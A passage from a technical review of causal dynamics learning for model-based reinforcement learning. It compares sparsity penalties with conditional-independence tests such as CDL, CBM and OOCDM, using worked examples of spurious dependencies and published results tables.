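Pandaram and colleagues also trained a plain network with two layers of 512 units to predict the next state, then measured the share of its derivatives that were close to zero. They set a more generous limit for the network, $10^{-6}$. Training increased this share, but it remained several orders of magnitude below the true share. Even in tasks where contact switches off many influences, the network's predictions still depended slightly on nearly every input.

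They then added different terms to the training loss. Some of these gave the network the simulator's true derivatives as an extra target, which would not be available on a real robot. This raised the share of zeros significantly but still left it far too low, and prediction accuracy hardly changed.

In two of the other results, a penalty on the size of all derivatives increased the share of zeros but made the predictions worse, while a penalty on only those derivatives that should be zero increased it without any loss of accuracy. The first penalty probably made predictions worse because it also shrinks the real influences. If the true derivative of the door's angle with respect to the push is 10, the penalty for that one correct dependency is ten times as large as for a spurious one of size 1. Counting edges, as VCD, SPARTAN and FCDL do, avoids this distortion because it penalises strong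 and weak influences equally.

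## How a sparse model comes to depend on the wrong variable

An edge penalty limits how many inputs a model uses, but it does not ensure that those inputs are causes. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the sparse dependencies in RIMs, SCOFF and neural production systems, which are learned without modelling causal relationships, "could still be spurious correlations". They also objected that no theory guarantees that training with an edge penalty produces a causal model. Yu, Ruan and Xing made the same objection in *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments* (2024). Hwang and colleagues have since proved that FCDL's penalty recovers the true graphs if it is small enough and several assumptions hold, so it matters how small the penalty must be and what happens when the assumptions fail.

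Wang and colleagues' evidence against sparse models is that neural production systems fail on unseen positions, but several faults contribute to that failure. A small example with a known answer isolates the effect of the sparsity penalty.

### The smallest set that predicts well enough

Suppose two crates stand on a platform with springs under it. $A$ and $B$ are the amounts by which their weights differ from the average crate. They are independent, each has variance 1, and neither changes within an episode. The target is how far the platform sinks below its usual height at the next step:

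$$Y = A + B + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon) = 0.1.$$

A display on the wall still shows the reading from an earlier weighing of the two crates together, $P = A + B + \eta$, where the error $\eta$ has variance 0.01. The display does not affect the platform, so $A$ and $B$ are the only causal parents of $Y$.

A model that uses $A$ and $B$ predicts their sum, and its mean squared error is the noise variance, 0.100. A model that uses only $P$ does best with the weight $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,P)/\mathrm{Var}(P) = 2/2.01$, or 0.995, and its error is then $2.1 - 2^2/2.01$, or 0.110. The table adds a penalty of $\lambda$ per input to these errors.

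| Inputs | Error | Total, $\lambda$ = 0.005 | Total, $\lambda$ = 0.05 | Error after $P$ becomes random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, $B$ and $P$ | 0.100 | 0.115 | 0.250 | 0.100 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0.100 | **0.110** | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| $P$ | 0.110 | 0.115 | **0.160** | 4.090 |
| $A$ | 1.100 | 1.105 | 1.150 | 1.100 |
| None | 2.100 | 2.100 | 2.100 | 2.100 |

The model that uses only $P$ has the lower total when $0.110 + \lambda < 0.100 + 2\lambda$, which means $\lambda$ must exceed about 0.01. A sparsity penalty favors the smallest set of inputs that predicts well enough, and here that set contains none of the causes.

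The last column shows the error when someone types random numbers into the display, with the same variance as before. The error of the model that uses $P$ rises to $2.1 + 0.995^2 \times 2.01$, or about 4.1, while always predicting zero gives 2.1. For example, if both crates are one unit heavier than average and the display shows −2, the model predicts −1.99 when the true value is about 2.

With unlimited data, a dense model fitted by ordinary least squares without a penalty avoids this mistake. It gives $A$ and $B$ a weight of 1 and the display $P$ a weight of 0, because once $A$ and $B$ are known, $P$ adds only its own reading error. The penalty therefore creates the spurious dependency in this example.

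The safe range for the penalty shrinks as the display becomes more accurate. If the reading error has variance 0.001, the model with $P$ scores better once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.001. The range also shrinks as the number of causes grows. With ten crates on the platform, $P$ replaces ten inputs with one, and the threshold falls to about 0.01/9, or 0.0011. This matters for robots because Pandaram and colleagues found that nearly every state variable influences nearly every other in standard control tasks, so a variable that summarises many parents can save many edges.

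Setting a target for the error, as SPARTAN does, causes the same problem if the target is loose. The model with $P$ alone meets a target of 0.110 but not one of 0.100.

If the display is perfectly accurate, any positive penalty makes the model select it, and least squares no longer has a unique solution. Yu and colleagues give an example of two systems that produce identical data. In both, a variable $s$ always equals $x^2$. In the first system, a third variable is $z = x + x^2$ plus noise, so only $x$ influences it. In the second, $z = x + s$ plus the same noise, so both $x$ and $s$ influence it. When $x$ is 3, $z$ is 12 on average in both systems. If someone sets $s$ to 0, the average stays at 12 in the first system and falls to 3 in the second. The smallest set of variables sufficient to predict $z$ is $x$ alone, which is correct only for the first system, and the two systems cannot be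 distinguished from passive data, however much is collected.

### When the penalty selects the cause

The penalty favours models with fewer inputs, whether or not those inputs are causes. Suppose the platform holds one crate of weight $C$, with variance 1, and the display shows a noisy copy of $C$ with the same error variance as before. The model with $C$ has an error of 0.100, and the model with the copy has an error of $1.1 - 1/1.01$, or 0.110. Each uses one input, so the model with $C$ has the lower total at every penalty. It remains the best model until $\lambda$ exceeds 1, when a model with no inputs becomes better. In the example with two crates, the model with the display had the lower total because the display replaced two causes with one input.

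A penalty also helps when data are scarce, because a dense model then fits noise. Suppose the model of the two-crate platform has 98 irrelevant inputs in addition to $A$ and $B$ but no display. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed, the expected error of least squares on new data is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{p}{n - p - 1}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $p$ is the number of inputs and $n$ is the number of independent observations. With one observation from each of 200 episodes, the model with all 100 inputs has an expected error of 0.201, and the model with only the two causes has 0.101. With 10,000 episodes the errors are 0.101 and 0.100, so the advantage of the sparse model almost disappears.

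This kind of error comes from chance correlations, which differ from one dataset to the next, whereas the dependence on the display comes from a real correlation that remains however much data the robot collects. A larger penalty removes more of the dependencies caused by chance correlations, but it makes the model more likely to depend on the display.

### No single penalty may be right

Wang and colleagues report that, in an edge-penalised model from earlier work, a large penalty often worsens predictions of rare events, while a small one fails to suppress spurious correlations linked to frequent events.

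A sparsity penalty can remove a real influence while keeping a spurious one. Suppose a real influence matters in one step out of 100 and lowers the loss by 0.5 in that step, so its average benefit is 0.005 per step. Suppose also that a spurious correlation is present in every step and lowers the training loss by 0.02. The penalty must be below 0.005 to keep the real influence and above 0.02 to remove the spurious one, so no single value does both.

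Wang and colleagues ran the penalised model in their robot-arm environment, which has 23 × 24 = 552 possible dependencies. It classified 84.4 per cent of them correctly and about 86 incorrectly. In their three colour-changing environments, its accuracy was 97.7 to 99.7 per cent. They chose the penalty by trying several values and keeping the one that gave the most accurate graph, but a developer outside a simulator would not have the true graph to compare against. In the grid world of blocks, whose true graph is dense, the best penalty was zero.

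### The knee of a simulated humanoid

In *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) removed some of a model's inputs by hand to test whether extra inputs harm it. They trained networks to predict the position of a simulated humanoid's left knee three or five steps ahead. One version received the whole state and the action. A second lacked the positions and velocities of the left shoulder and elbow, which seemed unrelated to the knee, and a third lacked those of the left hip and the knee itself.

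The second version predicted better than the one with every input, at both three and five steps, in an average over ten runs. The third was the worst. (The plot's label for the better version is the name that the appendix gives to the third, but the text is clear that removing the seemingly unrelated inputs helped.)

The result shows that a network can do better with fewer inputs, but it does not rule out that the shoulder and elbow affect the knee. A humanoid is one connected body, so swinging an arm may move the leg a little. The removed inputs may therefore be weak causes that are hard to learn from limited data. The experiment also does not distinguish chance correlations from those the agent's behaviour created.

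A second experiment by Tomar and colleagues suggests that spurious dependencies come from chance correlations in the training data. They trained two networks with different starting weights on different samples of an agent's experience, and penalized disagreement between them about one randomly chosen state variable at a time. If each network had fitted noise in its own data, the penalty would push both away from it. This method clearly beat ordinary training with about 200,000 to 500,000 samples. Ordinary training caught up as the data grew, but needed more data to do so for longer predictions.

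The method could not remove a correlation present in both samples. Two networks trained on the robot's morning routine would each fit some mixture of the push and the clock, and their predictions would match on every recorded morning. Tomar and colleagues acknowledge that their practical method does not always find the right causal parents.

### Missing and badly measured causes

In the platform example, unpenalised training gave the right answer because the state contained both causes. Suppose now that the model cannot see $A$. It can use $B$, whose weight it knows, and the display. The best prediction from both is

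$$\hat Y = B + \frac{P - B}{1.01} = 0.990\,P + 0.010\,B,$$

because $P - B$ is a noisy measurement of the hidden crate. The error is 0.110, compared with 1.100 for $B$ alone. Even with unlimited data and no penalty, nearly all the weight goes to the display, and the remaining cause gets almost none. If the display then shows random numbers, the error rises to about 4.05.

As with the espresso machine's barometer, relying on $P$ is sensible for prediction and wrong only for interventions on the display. Tomar and colleagues give a realistic example of a hidden cause, the friction between a robot and the floor. An earlier measurement of the robot's slip could serve as $P$, since it would indicate the friction without affecting the next step. To rule out such hidden causes, the theorem behind Wang and colleagues' conditional-independence test assumes that the state is fully observed.

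Measuring a cause poorly has a similar effect. In the version with a single crate, suppose the state records $C$ with an error variance of 0.05, while the copy on the display still has an error variance of 0.01. Least squares with unlimited data gives the recorded $C$ a weight of 0.165 and the display a weight of 0.826. If the penalty leaves the model only one input, it now selects the display, which gives an error of 0.110, compared with 0.148 for the recorded $C$. The penalty selected the cause in the earlier version only because the state recorded it without error.

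Some states also contain the same information twice. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose state lists both the joint angles and the position of the hand, and their theorem does not cover states with this redundancy. The joint angles determine the hand's position, so the recorded position is like a perfectly accurate display. Changing that record in software does not move the arm, but a model that uses it in place of the joint angles would predict that the arm moves.

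### Correlations created by the agent's behaviour

The data for a dynamics model usually come from an agent, whose behavior can make an irrelevant variable an excellent predictor. Yu and colleagues describe an agent that moves along a line and chooses its acceleration. The state consists of the time $T$, the position $X$ and the velocity $V$, which all start at zero. The agent speeds up if its velocity is below 1, slows down if it is above 1 and otherwise does nothing.

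With steps of one second, the next position is $X + V$. The data begin as follows:

| Time $T$ | Position $X$ | Velocity $V$ | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The next position always equals the time. Yu and colleagues warn that a dense model may learn this relation and then fail when the agent changes its policy. An edge penalty makes this failure more likely, because the true rule uses two inputs and the false one uses only time. If the agent follows its policy exactly, the two rules fit equally well, so any positive penalty selects the false one. Suppose the agent later speeds up to 2 metres per second and stays at that speed. At $T = 10$ its next position is 19 metres, but the model predicts 10 metres.

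Varying the agent's speed during training would help, because position would then be less correlated with time and the clock would predict less well. Small variations may not be enough, since relying on the clock still gives a lower total loss if the extra error is smaller than the penalty for one more input.

Yu and colleagues also put misleading correlations into some of their test environments. One contains several blocks whose variables change by a linear rule, and a "total" that depends on the largest values among the blocks. They trained the same penalised method that Wang and colleagues had used for comparison, then tested it from starting states that were unlikely in training. The table gives the average log-likelihood, which is higher when the model assigns more probability to the true outcomes.

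| Blocks | Penalised, familiar states | Penalised, unfamiliar states | Dense, familiar states | Dense, unfamiliar states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.4 | −60.1 | 10.1 | −72,000 |
| 5 | 10.8 | −5,500 | −2.2 | −15,000,000 |
| 10 | −10.4 | −139 | −75.3 | −781 |

The penalised model did better than the dense one throughout, but its predictions still collapsed on unfamiliar states. Wrong edges are probably not the only cause. The method of Wang and colleagues, which tests each dependency separately, kept a score of 11.5 on unfamiliar states with two blocks, but it also collapsed with five and ten. Yu and colleagues attribute part of the error to having too little data for so many variables.

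### Mixed-up state variables

In the examples so far, each input is a meaningful quantity. A model that learns from images has to construct its own variables, and these may be mixtures of such quantities. If an encoder stores $u = A + B$ and $v = A - B$, an outcome that depends only on $A$ appears to depend on both $u$ and $v$. Even a correct graph over $u$ and $v$ is then little help in deciding which physical quantity to change.

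Sparsity can sometimes separate mixed variables. Suppose one outcome depends only on $A$ and another only on $B$. Predicting them from $A$ and $B$ takes two dependencies, while predicting them from the mixtures $u$ and $v$ takes four, so an edge penalty favours $A$ and $B$. *CausalWAM* contains a similar theorem about which state variables affect which parts of an action. Under its conditions, a model with no more dependencies than the true system recovers the true pattern, up to relabelling of the variables. Without this limit, the learned pattern can contain extra dependencies, but setting the limit requires the true number of dependencies, which a designer normally does not know.

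The sparsest description is not always the true one. If crate $B$ sits on a shelf attached to the platform, the shelf bends by $B$ and the platform sinks by $A + B$, which makes three dependencies. An encoder that stores $A + B$ and $B$ as its two variables needs only two dependencies, one for each outcome. It predicts perfectly, but replacing crate $B$ changes both variables. The theorem in *CausalWAM* does not cover this case, because its conditions rule out any description with fewer dependencies than the true one.

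*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* shows the same limit in experiments that recover the physical parameters of simulated systems. Models with a sparse global graph separated the parameters in two environments, one with a pair of particles and one with springs, where the global graph met the theory's condition. VCD, which has one graph for all states, did not separate them at all where links existed only during the single time step of a collision. SPARTAN, whose graph changes with the state, separated them in every environment tested.

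### A sparse mask that always selected a nuisance

*Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, September 2026) tests most directly whether sparsity finds the right variable. It uses a simulated system with seven slots. Four slots hold objects on a ring, where each object influences the next, and the other three hold nuisance variables that the action cannot affect. An action consists of a contact point and a push, and does not specify its target. The contact point is shifted slightly from the target towards the next object on the ring, with some noise. The push changes only its target in the first step, and its effect travels round the ring over the next two steps.

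A hidden context set the nuisance values and biased the choice of action, so nuisance values and actions were strongly correlated (0.95) in training. The test data reversed this correlation. The experiments on RIMs and SPARTAN did not include this kind of test.

Resani and Shi's sparse model has a mask that determines where the action enters. The mask gives each slot a weight, the weights add up to one, and an extra term in the training loss favours concentrating them on few slots. The slots then exchange messages, which can carry the action's effect to other slots. They compared this model with one that has no mask, and also tried two additional training losses, described below. The table shows results on the reversed data from one training run.

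| Model | Action enters the right slot | Weight on nuisance slots | Error in the predicted effect | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask, effect loss | – | – | 0.00035 | 0.0027 |
| Sparse mask | 0% | 100% | 0.011 | 0.0087 |
| Sparse mask, effect loss | 0% | 100% | 0.010 | 0.0086 |
| Sparse mask, effect and support losses | 99.95% | 0.008% | 0.00093 | 0.0034 |

The mask concentrated on one slot, as the loss required, but in every test case that slot was a nuisance. A random choice among the seven slots would have picked the correct one about one time in seven. When Resani and Shi ranked only the four objects by their mask weights, the correct object came first 24 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

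Both added losses use a simulator that can restore a saved state exactly. Resani and Shi run it twice from the same state with the same noise, once with the action and once without. The difference between the two futures is the effect of the action, which the effect loss trains the model to predict. This loss did not move the mask to the right slot, because messages between slots can carry an effect from any slot to wherever it is needed.

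The support loss uses only the first step after the action, when only the target has changed. It calculates each slot's share of the total change and trains the mask to match those shares. If only the second object moved, its share is 1 and the loss is $-\log m_2$, where $m_2$ is the mask's weight on that object. A weight of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, and 0.99 gives 0.01. With this loss, the model chose the right slot in 99.95 per cent of cases.

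When Resani and Shi added the support loss, they also lowered the mask's temperature, which makes its weights sharper. They did not run the other models at the lower temperature, so either change could have contributed to the improvement. The support loss is the more likely explanation, because the mask was already sharp without it and needed to move to a different slot.

The sparse mask does not always fail. In an earlier, easier system with three objects and one nuisance, every version with a mask ranked the right object first among the objects, and the plain sparse mask put only 2.6 per cent of its weight on the nuisance. The support loss reduced this to 0.02 per cent. The researchers replaced that system because it could not distinguish their methods, and chose the harder one to do so. A sparse mask may therefore find the right target when the data make it obvious, but can miss it completely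 when a correlated nuisance is available.

A developer would not have detected the problem from the prediction errors. The model without a mask has the lowest error, but it does not represent where the action enters. Resani and Shi found the same in a ring of six objects when they recorded the system less often. If four stages of influence fit between two observations, an object three places along the ring appears to respond immediately, and a chain of influences looks the same as several direct ones. The score for recovering the direct links fell from 0.999 to 0.337 (1 is perfect), while the prediction error stayed between 0.0103 and 0.0105.

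A model that has found where the action enters can still let a nuisance affect its prediction by other routes. In a version of Push-T that supplied the positions directly, Resani and Shi added sensor noise to the robot's and block's positions, along with nuisance variables correlated with the contact between them. As with the badly measured crate, the nuisances help to make up for the noise. When the correlation reversed, the prediction error of an ordinary model rose to 2.9 times its earlier level. A model with learned gates between the slots did no better, at 3.1 times, although its gates matched the true routes of influence almost perfectly. The gates controlled how the action's effect spread, but the part of the model that predicts the next state without the action could still use the nuisances.

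To correct this, they trained the model on pairs of examples that differed only in the nuisance values, and penalised any difference within a pair in its predictions for the robot and the block. In the two runs not used to choose the penalty's strength, the error on the reversed data fell by 44 and 55 per cent, while the error on familiar data rose by about 4 per cent.

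## Testing each dependency for conditional independence

On the platform with two crates, an edge penalty can select the display because the penalty is smaller for one input than for two. Another rule keeps an input only if it improves the prediction when the model already has all the other inputs. This rule keeps the crates and drops the display, because the platform's next height is conditionally independent of the display given the crates.

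Wang and colleagues based Causal Dynamics Learning (CDL) on this rule. CDL tests every current variable, and the action, against every next-step variable. For the room with two doors and a clock, that is 12 tests.

### Five assumptions and a theorem

The theorem behind CDL makes five assumptions about the environment:

1. The causal graph explains every conditional independence in the data. Once a variable's parents are known, nothing else except its own effects carries information about it (the causal Markov condition), and no further independences arise by coincidence (faithfulness).
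2. The state records everything relevant, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action.
3. Every variable influences its own next value.
4. Influences run from one step to the next, never backwards and never within a single step.
5. Given the current state and the action, the next values of the variables are independent of each other.

Wang and colleagues call all but the last two of these assumptions common in the field. The fourth excludes states that contain the same information twice, and the fifth often fails for images.

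Under these assumptions, a single test settles each dependency:

$$s^i_t \not\perp s^j_{t+1} \mid \{a_t,\, s_t \setminus s^i_t\} \;\Rightarrow\; s^i_t \to s^j_{t+1}.$$

Yu and colleagues prove that variable $i$ is a causal parent of variable $j$ if and only if $i$ still carries information about the next value of $j$ when the action and all other current variables are known.

The proof rules out every explanation for a dependence except an arrow. Suppose door A's current angle helps predict door B's next angle, although no arrow connects them. Something earlier must then have influenced both. If the state records that earlier cause, it can affect door B only through the current state, which the test already holds fixed, so it cannot explain the dependence.

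The harder case is a cause missing from the state, such as a gust of wind that moves door A now and door B one step later. Suppose door A stood at 20 degrees, nobody pushed it, and it now stands at 25. The gust can be inferred from the two angles together, but not from the current angle alone. The previous state would help predict door B even when the current state is known, which contradicts the second assumption. The third assumption matters here because comparing the angles works only if a door's old angle affects its new one.

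Wang and colleagues give a shorter proof for the action, in which the action has no parents in the graph. A real agent reacts to the state, but the test holds the state fixed. The argument fails if the agent reacts to something the state omits.

### Measuring what a variable adds

CDL measures the extra information by the conditional mutual information (CMI):

$$\mathrm{CMI}^{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(s^j_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t)}{p(s^j_{t+1} \mid a_t, s_t \setminus s^i_t)}\right].$$

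The numerator is the probability that a model with all the inputs assigns to the observed outcome, and the denominator is the probability from a model without variable $i$. If variable $i$ adds nothing, the two are equal and the CMI is zero. CDL draws an arrow if the CMI reaches a threshold $\epsilon$. Wang and colleagues used thresholds of 0.01 and 0.02.

For normally distributed variables, the CMI is half the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two error variances. The platform example then gives the following values:

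| Variable left out | Error without it | Error with all inputs | CMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate $A$ | 0.110 | 0.100 | 0.047 |
| Crate $B$ | 0.110 | 0.100 | 0.047 |
| Display | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |

With either threshold, CDL keeps both crates and drops the display, whereas an edge penalty above 0.01 does the opposite.

The margin depends on how accurate the display is. If its reading error has variance 0.001 instead of 0.01, the model can work out one crate almost exactly from the display and the other crate, so the CMI of each crate falls to 0.005, while the display's stays at zero. CDL then drops all three variables, and its prediction error rises from 0.1 to 2.1. The robot's morning routine causes the same problem. The push and the hour make each other redundant, so the test removes both, while a penalty would keep one of them. These mistakes can be detected because CDL then predicts much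 worse than a dense model.

### One network for each predicted variable

Estimating every CMI separately would take a model for each pair of variables, or more than 500 models for a robot-arm task with 23 state variables. CDL needs only one network per predicted variable, 23 in this case. Each network works in four steps:

1. It turns the action and each current variable into a separate feature vector.
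2. It replaces the features of any variable it should ignore with $-\infty$.
3. It takes the largest value in each position across all the vectors.
4. A final set of layers turns the result into a probability distribution for the next value.

Suppose the features are (2, −1) for the push, (0, 3) for door A and (1, 1) for the clock. The combined vector is (2, 3), and hiding the clock leaves it unchanged. If an hour never seen in training changed the clock's features to (50, 1), the combined vector would become (50, 3), which could ruin the prediction. Hiding the clock by setting its features to $-\infty$ keeps the vector at (2, 3) whatever the hour.

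At each update, CDL trains the network to predict with all inputs and with one randomly chosen input hidden. These two predictions give the two probabilities in the CMI. Less often, it also trains the network to predict from the parents found so far. CDL computes the CMI on a held-out tenth of the data, so a correlation that exists only by chance in the training data should not count as a dependency.

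### Rewarding the agent for exposing mistakes

A test can find only the dependencies that appear in the data. For the robot-arm task, Wang and colleagues therefore trained a second agent to collect data, with the reward

$$r_t = \tanh\left(\tau \sum_j \log \frac{\hat p(s^j_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{\hat p(s^j_{t+1} \mid \mathrm{PA}_j)}\right),$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_j$ is the set of parents found so far for variable $j$, and $\tau$ is a scaling factor. The reward is high when the dense prediction beats the prediction from the learned graph, which usually means that the graph lacks an arrow. For example, suppose the arm presses against a cube that is fixed to the table, and the graph has no arrow from the cube to the arm. If the dense model gives a probability of 0.5 to the arm stopping and the graph-based model gives 0.05, the logarithm is 2.3, and the agent learns to seek out such contacts.

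Graphs learned from this agent's data were slightly more accurate, at 90.2 per cent, than graphs learned when the agent chose its skills at random (89.1 per cent) or was rewarded for any large prediction error (88.9 per cent). One percentage point is five or six of the graph's 552 possible dependencies. The agent rewarded for large errors kept moving the loose cube, because a moving cube is hard to predict, and neglected the other objects.

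### How accurate the graphs were

The comparison method learns its graph with an edge penalty. *Task-Independent Causal State Abstraction* (2021), by four of the five CDL researchers, introduced it a year before CDL. The CDL researchers tested both methods in the colour-changing environment, which they call chemical, with three different graphs, and in the robot-arm environment. The robot arm's table has a loose cube, a fixed cube, a cube that moves at random, and three randomly moving markers that affect nothing.

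In the table below, accuracy is the percentage of possible arrows that a method classified correctly. Recall is the percentage of real arrows that it found, and precision is the percentage of its arrows that are real.

| Environment | Accuracy, CDL | Accuracy, penalty | Recall, CDL | Recall, penalty | Precision, CDL | Precision, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, collider | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 89.1 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
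| Chemical, chain | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 94.2 | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| Chemical, full | 99.1 | 97.7 | 91.7 | 79.4 | 96.8 | 91.7 |
| Robot arm | 90.2 | 84.4 | 61.2 | 45.9 | 98.0 | 83.9 |

The robot-arm figures imply that about 135 of the 552 possible arrows are real. A graph with no arrows would be about 75 per cent accurate, so CDL's 90.2 per cent is less impressive than it looks. CDL found roughly 83 of the real arrows, missed 52 and added one or two false ones. The penalised method found about 62, missed 73 and added 12 false ones.

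The penalised model's mistakes fit the trade-off between frequent and rare events. It kept many spurious inputs for predicting the markers, which move at every step, but dropped the real influence of the fixed cube, which only occasionally blocks the arm.

CDL largely avoids the false arrows, but it misses rare dependencies because the CMI is an average over all steps. If the cube's position matters in one step out of 200, and knowing it raises the log-probability by 1 in that step, its CMI is 0.005, which is below the threshold. In all three training runs, CDL found only part of the influence that the fixed cube and the randomly moving cube have on the arm.

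CDL has no penalty to tune, which Wang and colleagues present as an advantage, but it needs a threshold instead. After training, they chose each method's threshold to give the best match with the true graph, just as they had chosen the penalty. In the robot-arm task, the penalised method gave a real arrow a higher score than an absent one 89 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for CDL. This measure does not depend on the choice of threshold.

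Even a correct graph can be easy to misread. In the chemical chain, each object's colour depends on the colour of the object before it. When an action recolours the first object, the whole chain changes within one step. The second object's new colour depends on the first object's new colour, which the action sets, not on the first object's old colour. The correct step-to-step graph therefore has arrows from the action to the colours but none from one object's colour to the next, so it doesn't show the chain.

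### Predictions and tasks

When the researchers moved objects or markers to unseen positions, CDL's predictions for the other variables barely changed, unlike those of the dense models. The exception was one robot-arm run in which CDL had wrongly kept a marker as an input, and its accuracy fell slightly.

Dense models did not always fail. In the chemical environment, the training positions had a standard deviation of 0.01. With the collider graph, a dense graph network matched CDL when the test positions had a standard deviation of 100 and fell behind only at more extreme values. In the robot-arm environment, the dense network deteriorated severely at a standard deviation of 1. The benefit of the correct graph thus depends on both the complexity of the environment and the size of the shift.

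The graph also shows which variables an agent can ignore when it plans. CDL keeps the variables that the action can change, directly or through others, and those that affect them. It drops the rest, such as the clock in the room with two doors. With this smaller state, agents learned to lift and stack cubes from less experience than with the other methods, and did best on unfamiliar states. The advantage was smaller in two easier tasks, matching colours and reaching a position.

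### Where the test gives nothing or fails

CDL has no advantage if the true graph is dense, as in the grid world of blocks. Both CDL and the penalised method recovered that graph perfectly, so both learned an ordinary dense model.

If the state omits a cause, the test can keep a wrong variable by a wide margin. On the platform with crate $A$ hidden, the display's CMI is 1.15, more than 50 times the higher threshold.

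Measurement error can even reverse the test's result. In the version with a single, badly measured crate, the display's CMI is 0.155 and the recorded weight's is 0.0075, so with a threshold of 0.01, CDL would keep the display and drop the weight, which is the actual cause. Yu and colleagues prove that the test tolerates mild observation noise, so the outcome depends on how large the noise is compared with the threshold.

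If a robot arm's state includes both its joint angles and its hand position, each is redundant given the other, so the test may remove both.

The tests can also miss a cause that lies further back in time than the steps they cover. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* describes a door that opens three steps after an agent operates a switch. When the tests covered fewer than three past steps, they found none of the true mechanism. With three or more, they found about 60 per cent of it.

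Finally, CDL learns one graph for all states, so it does poorly when a variable's real parents have no effect on it in some states, as in Hwang and colleagues' tests where the first object is red.

### More variables

The number of tests grows with the square of the number of variables, and each test takes longer when there are more variables to hold fixed. Yu and colleagues found that CDL's testing took 1.4 seconds with 12 variables and 716 seconds with 66, though the amounts of data differed.

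Their own model, OOCDM, reduces the work by testing classes of objects instead of individual objects. In the strategy game StarCraft, for example, one test checks whether the position of any enemy unit of one type affects the health of any marine. This assumes that objects of the same class are interchangeable. OOCDM also uses the same prediction functions for every object in a class. With 66 variables, its tests took 66 seconds.

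Yu and colleagues compared four versions on the environment with linear blocks and a "total". The table gives the average log-likelihood on unfamiliar starting states, and a higher value is better.

| Model | Tested graph | Functions shared within a class | 2 blocks | 5 blocks | 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDL | Yes | No | 11.5 | −5.3 million | −4.2 million |
| CDL with attention | Yes | No | −600,000 | −1.1 billion | −190 million |
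| OOCDM without a graph | No | Yes | −46,000 | −40 million | −5,400 |
| OOCDM | Yes | Yes | 21.3 | 13.5 | 15.6 |

CDL with attention found more accurate graphs than plain CDL but predicted far worse on unfamiliar states. The researchers attribute the worse predictions to its more flexible network, which overfits the limited data. A correct list of parents identifies which inputs a model should use, but the model still has to learn their effects from data. In this environment the model needed both the graph and the shared functions.

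### Scoring outcomes instead of predicting them

The original CDL uses an explicit model, which predicts a variable's next value directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that explicit models are poorly suited to contact. A block stays still until the robot touches it, so its motion jumps from zero. With limited data, an explicit network tends to smooth out the jump. If the block either stays put or moves one centimetre, the network may predict half a centimetre near the point of contact.

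Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM) uses an implicit model, a network that scores a candidate for the next value given the current state and action. To predict, it scores 8,192 candidates and picks the best, so its prediction can jump between zero and one centimetre without passing through the values in between.

CBM estimates the CMI by subtracting the score of a model without a variable from the score of a model with it. An earlier technique trained a separate network to capture this difference, but that network used the other variables directly and overstated what the tested variable added. CBM also penalises scores with very sharp peaks. When an outcome is almost certain, the peak is so narrow that random candidates nearly always miss it, which makes the estimate unreliable.

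The table compares the two kinds of model in two robot environments with irrelevant variables added. The last column gives the percentage of state variables that each model correctly kept or dropped for particular tasks.

| Environment | Model | Graph accuracy | Variables correctly kept or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Explicit | 87.5 | 53.2 (pick up), 59.6 (stack) |
| Blocks | Implicit | 90.5 | 95.7 (pick up), 95.7 (stack) |
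| Tool use | Explicit | 82.6 | 80.0 |
| Tool use | Implicit | 85.5 | 98.8 |

Three points of graph accuracy made a much larger difference to the choice of variables. CBM keeps every variable that affects the reward, plus everything that affects those variables through any number of steps. One false arrow can therefore bring in a whole group of irrelevant variables. (For this comparison, the researchers supplied the true links between variables and reward.)

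The explicit model relied on more spurious dependencies and did worse on unfamiliar states, while the implicit model tended to miss real dependencies that rarely show up. In the blocks environment, the implicit model's prediction error was 0.05, compared with 0.09 for the explicit model, but it took 163 seconds instead of 6 to predict 25,000 steps. With 2,048 candidates, the implicit model's error was 0.06 and its time was 48 seconds.

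CBM also corrects a weakness in how CDL selects variables for planning. CDL drops a traffic light because a car cannot change it and it does not physically act on the car. CBM tests which variables affect the reward, so it keeps the light if running it lowers the reward. Wang, Wang and colleagues warn that neither method can make up for poor data. The data should come from varied policies, because a single policy can leave spurious correlations that no test on its data will remove.

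### Images and changing graphs

In 2025, researchers began to use these tests on images and with graphs that change over time. Feng, Lippe and Magliacane (2025), in *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, describe FIOC-WM, which divides an image into slots and learns which pairs of objects interact at each step. They tried CDL's test and two kinds of learned yes-or-no mask. All three recovered the true interactions better than attention weights did, including in scenes with new combinations of object properties. One of the learned masks did best, especially with many objects, so the test no longer did better than learned connections in this setting.

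Replacing the interaction graph with links between all objects reduced the success rate on a set of household robot tasks from 81 to 63 per cent, and from 70 to 52 per cent on new combinations. FIOC-WM depends on a pretrained model to find the objects, and its interaction models work mainly for kinds of object it has already seen.

Graphs can also be learned without independence tests. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) learns graphs in the chemical environments either with these tests or by optimising a score, and reports better graphs than earlier methods. *Causal Process Models* (Orujlu, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for a changing graph as a reinforcement-learning problem.

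*Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) raises the question of whether a model needs the tested graph at all. It uses the tests to produce a soft mask, which weights each input by the strength of the evidence for its link to the target. Across 1,240 trained models, graph accuracy and prediction in unfamiliar situations improved together because both were better on datasets where the agents acted more randomly. Among models trained on equally random data, the relationship disappeared, and a model without any graph did as well as the masked one.

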